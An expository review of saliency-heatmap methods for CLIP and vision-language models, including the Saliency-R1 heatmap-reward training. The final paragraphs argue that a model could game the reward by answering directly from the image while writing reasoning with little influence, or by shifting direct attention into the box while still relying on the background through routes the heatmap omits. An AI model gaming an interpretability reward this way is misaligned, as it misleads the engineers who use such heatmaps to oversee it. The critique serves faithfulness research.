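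Moeller and colleagues tested the scores by changing captions, which avoids damaging the images. In 100 captions, they replaced one object with another that was plausible but wrong. The similarity between image and caption fell in 95.2% of cases, and so did the score linking the changed word to the original object. On a second set with automatically generated captions, the similarity fell in 89.1% of cases and the score in 74.1%. This is good evidence that the scores follow the model's behavior, although the test covers only the direction of the changes, not their size.

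The pair scores also suggest that CLIP penalises mismatches. In photographs of two named objects, the score between a name and its own object was positive in 97.1% of cases, while the score between a name and the other object was negative in 65.6%. A heatmap that sets negative values to zero would not show these penalties.

For each of three models, Moeller and colleagues examined about 200 cases in which the scores mostly missed the object. About half were scenes whose objects usually appear together, such as bathrooms and baseball fields. Moeller and colleagues see these misses as a weakness of CLIP, which may not learn to tell such objects apart. If so, the heatmap is faithful in these cases even though it fails the comparison with boxes drawn by people.

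Moeller and colleagues apply the method to the second-to-last layer because tracing the scores back to the pixels takes a lot of computation. The positions of the scores can therefore be misleading, as in other heatmaps based on late layers.

Shankar and colleagues found that the scores also resemble human eye movements. People who hear "the boy will eat" tend to look at a cake before anyone mentions it. On 18 drawings from a classic experiment, four CLIP models gave the cake or its equivalent a larger share of the score after a verb like "eat" than after one like "move". This shows that the models have learned which objects go with which verbs, but it is evidence only of plausibility. Shankar and colleagues consider negative scores unreliable and so set them to zero, which is a reason for caution about the penalties for mismatches.

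### Rewarding a model for its heatmap

CLIP outputs only a similarity score, but newer models answer questions about images in words and often write out their reasoning first. In *Saliency-R1*, Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026) train such a model to produce heatmaps that highlight the relevant part of the image, hoping to make the model's written reasoning more faithful.

These models turn an image into a series of vectors and generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each attention layer adds a contribution from every image patch to a token's logit. Gong and colleagues' heatmap adds up these direct contributions and sets negative totals to zero. It leaves out indirect contributions, such as information from the image that reaches the token through an earlier word. They acknowledge that slower methods may be more faithful, but they needed a heatmap fast enough to use during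 training.

To include the reasoning, they multiply the attention from the reasoning to the image by the attention from the answer to the reasoning. Suppose the answer's attention weights on two reasoning words are 0.6 and 0.1, and those words' weights on an image patch are 0.5 and 0.2. The patch's combined weight is 0.6 · 0.5 + 0.1 · 0.2 = 0.32, which replaces the direct attention from the answer to the patch.

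Training uses 8,080 questions, each with a box around the part of the image that matters. The model writes eight responses to each question. A response earns one point for a correct answer, one for the right format, and up to one more for the share of its heatmap inside the box. Two correct, well-formatted responses with shares of 0.2 and 0.6 would earn 2.2 and 2.6. Training then makes responses with above-average rewards more likely.

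Gong and colleagues ran deletion and insertion tests on Qwen2.5-VL-3B before this training. The scores measure how probable the model's original response remains, where 0 is its level for a blank image and 100 its level for the full one. These are the results on COCO after removing or restoring some of the pixels:

| Method | Deletion, 5% | Deletion, 30% | Insertion, 15% | Insertion, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
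| Raw attention | 84.4 | 73.5 | −0.1 | 16.0 |
| TAM | 83.9 | 73.3 | 23.5 | 45.2 |
| AttnLRP | 76.4 | 52.9 | 12.1 | 45.7 |
| Gong and colleagues | 71.0 | 50.3 | 14.4 | 45.2 |

AttnLRP is a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers, and TAM is a method for models that generate text. The new heatmap was best on deletion and close to the best on insertion at 30%, which is a good result for a method that takes so little compute. But Gong and colleagues don't report these scores for a model trained with the reward, and training could change how well the heatmap reflects the model.

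Training with the heatmap reward raised the share inside the box from 19.3% to 30.1% in the larger 7B model. The same training without that reward reached 25.3%, so the reward accounts for about five points. Twelve volunteers rated ten of the trained model's explanations 4.5 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.6 for the original model. Both results measure agreement with people, and the share inside the box is also the quantity that training rewarded.

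Average accuracy over nine benchmarks was also 1.5 points higher than without the heatmap reward. More than half of this gain came from one benchmark, in which the model must find the odd one out among similar objects. The reward therefore seems to improve the model's visual perception, especially on tasks that depend on noticing one region, but higher accuracy does not necessarily make the model's reasons more faithful.

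A test with noisy images is more relevant. Gong and colleagues report that noise on the foreground hurt the trained model more than the original, which suggests that it depends more on those pixels. They also report that noise on the background hurt it less, but their figures do not support this. The trained model lost at least as much accuracy as the original in all four noise conditions.

None of these tests shows that the answer depends on the written reasoning. Gong and colleagues argue that a model that bypasses its reasoning will get a low heatmap reward, because little information passes from the image through the reasoning to the answer. But the reward is the share of the heatmap's total score that falls inside the box, which stays the same if every score shrinks to a tenth. A model could therefore take its answer straight from the image, write reasoning that has little influence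 on it, and still earn the full reward.

Training can also improve the heatmap without changing what the model relies on, because the heatmap omits indirect routes and negative contributions. The model might keep using the background through those routes while its direct attention moves into the box. An engineer who later used the same heatmap to look for reliance on the background would be falsely reassured. To test the written reasoning without the heatmap, one could change a fact in it and check whether the answer changes too.
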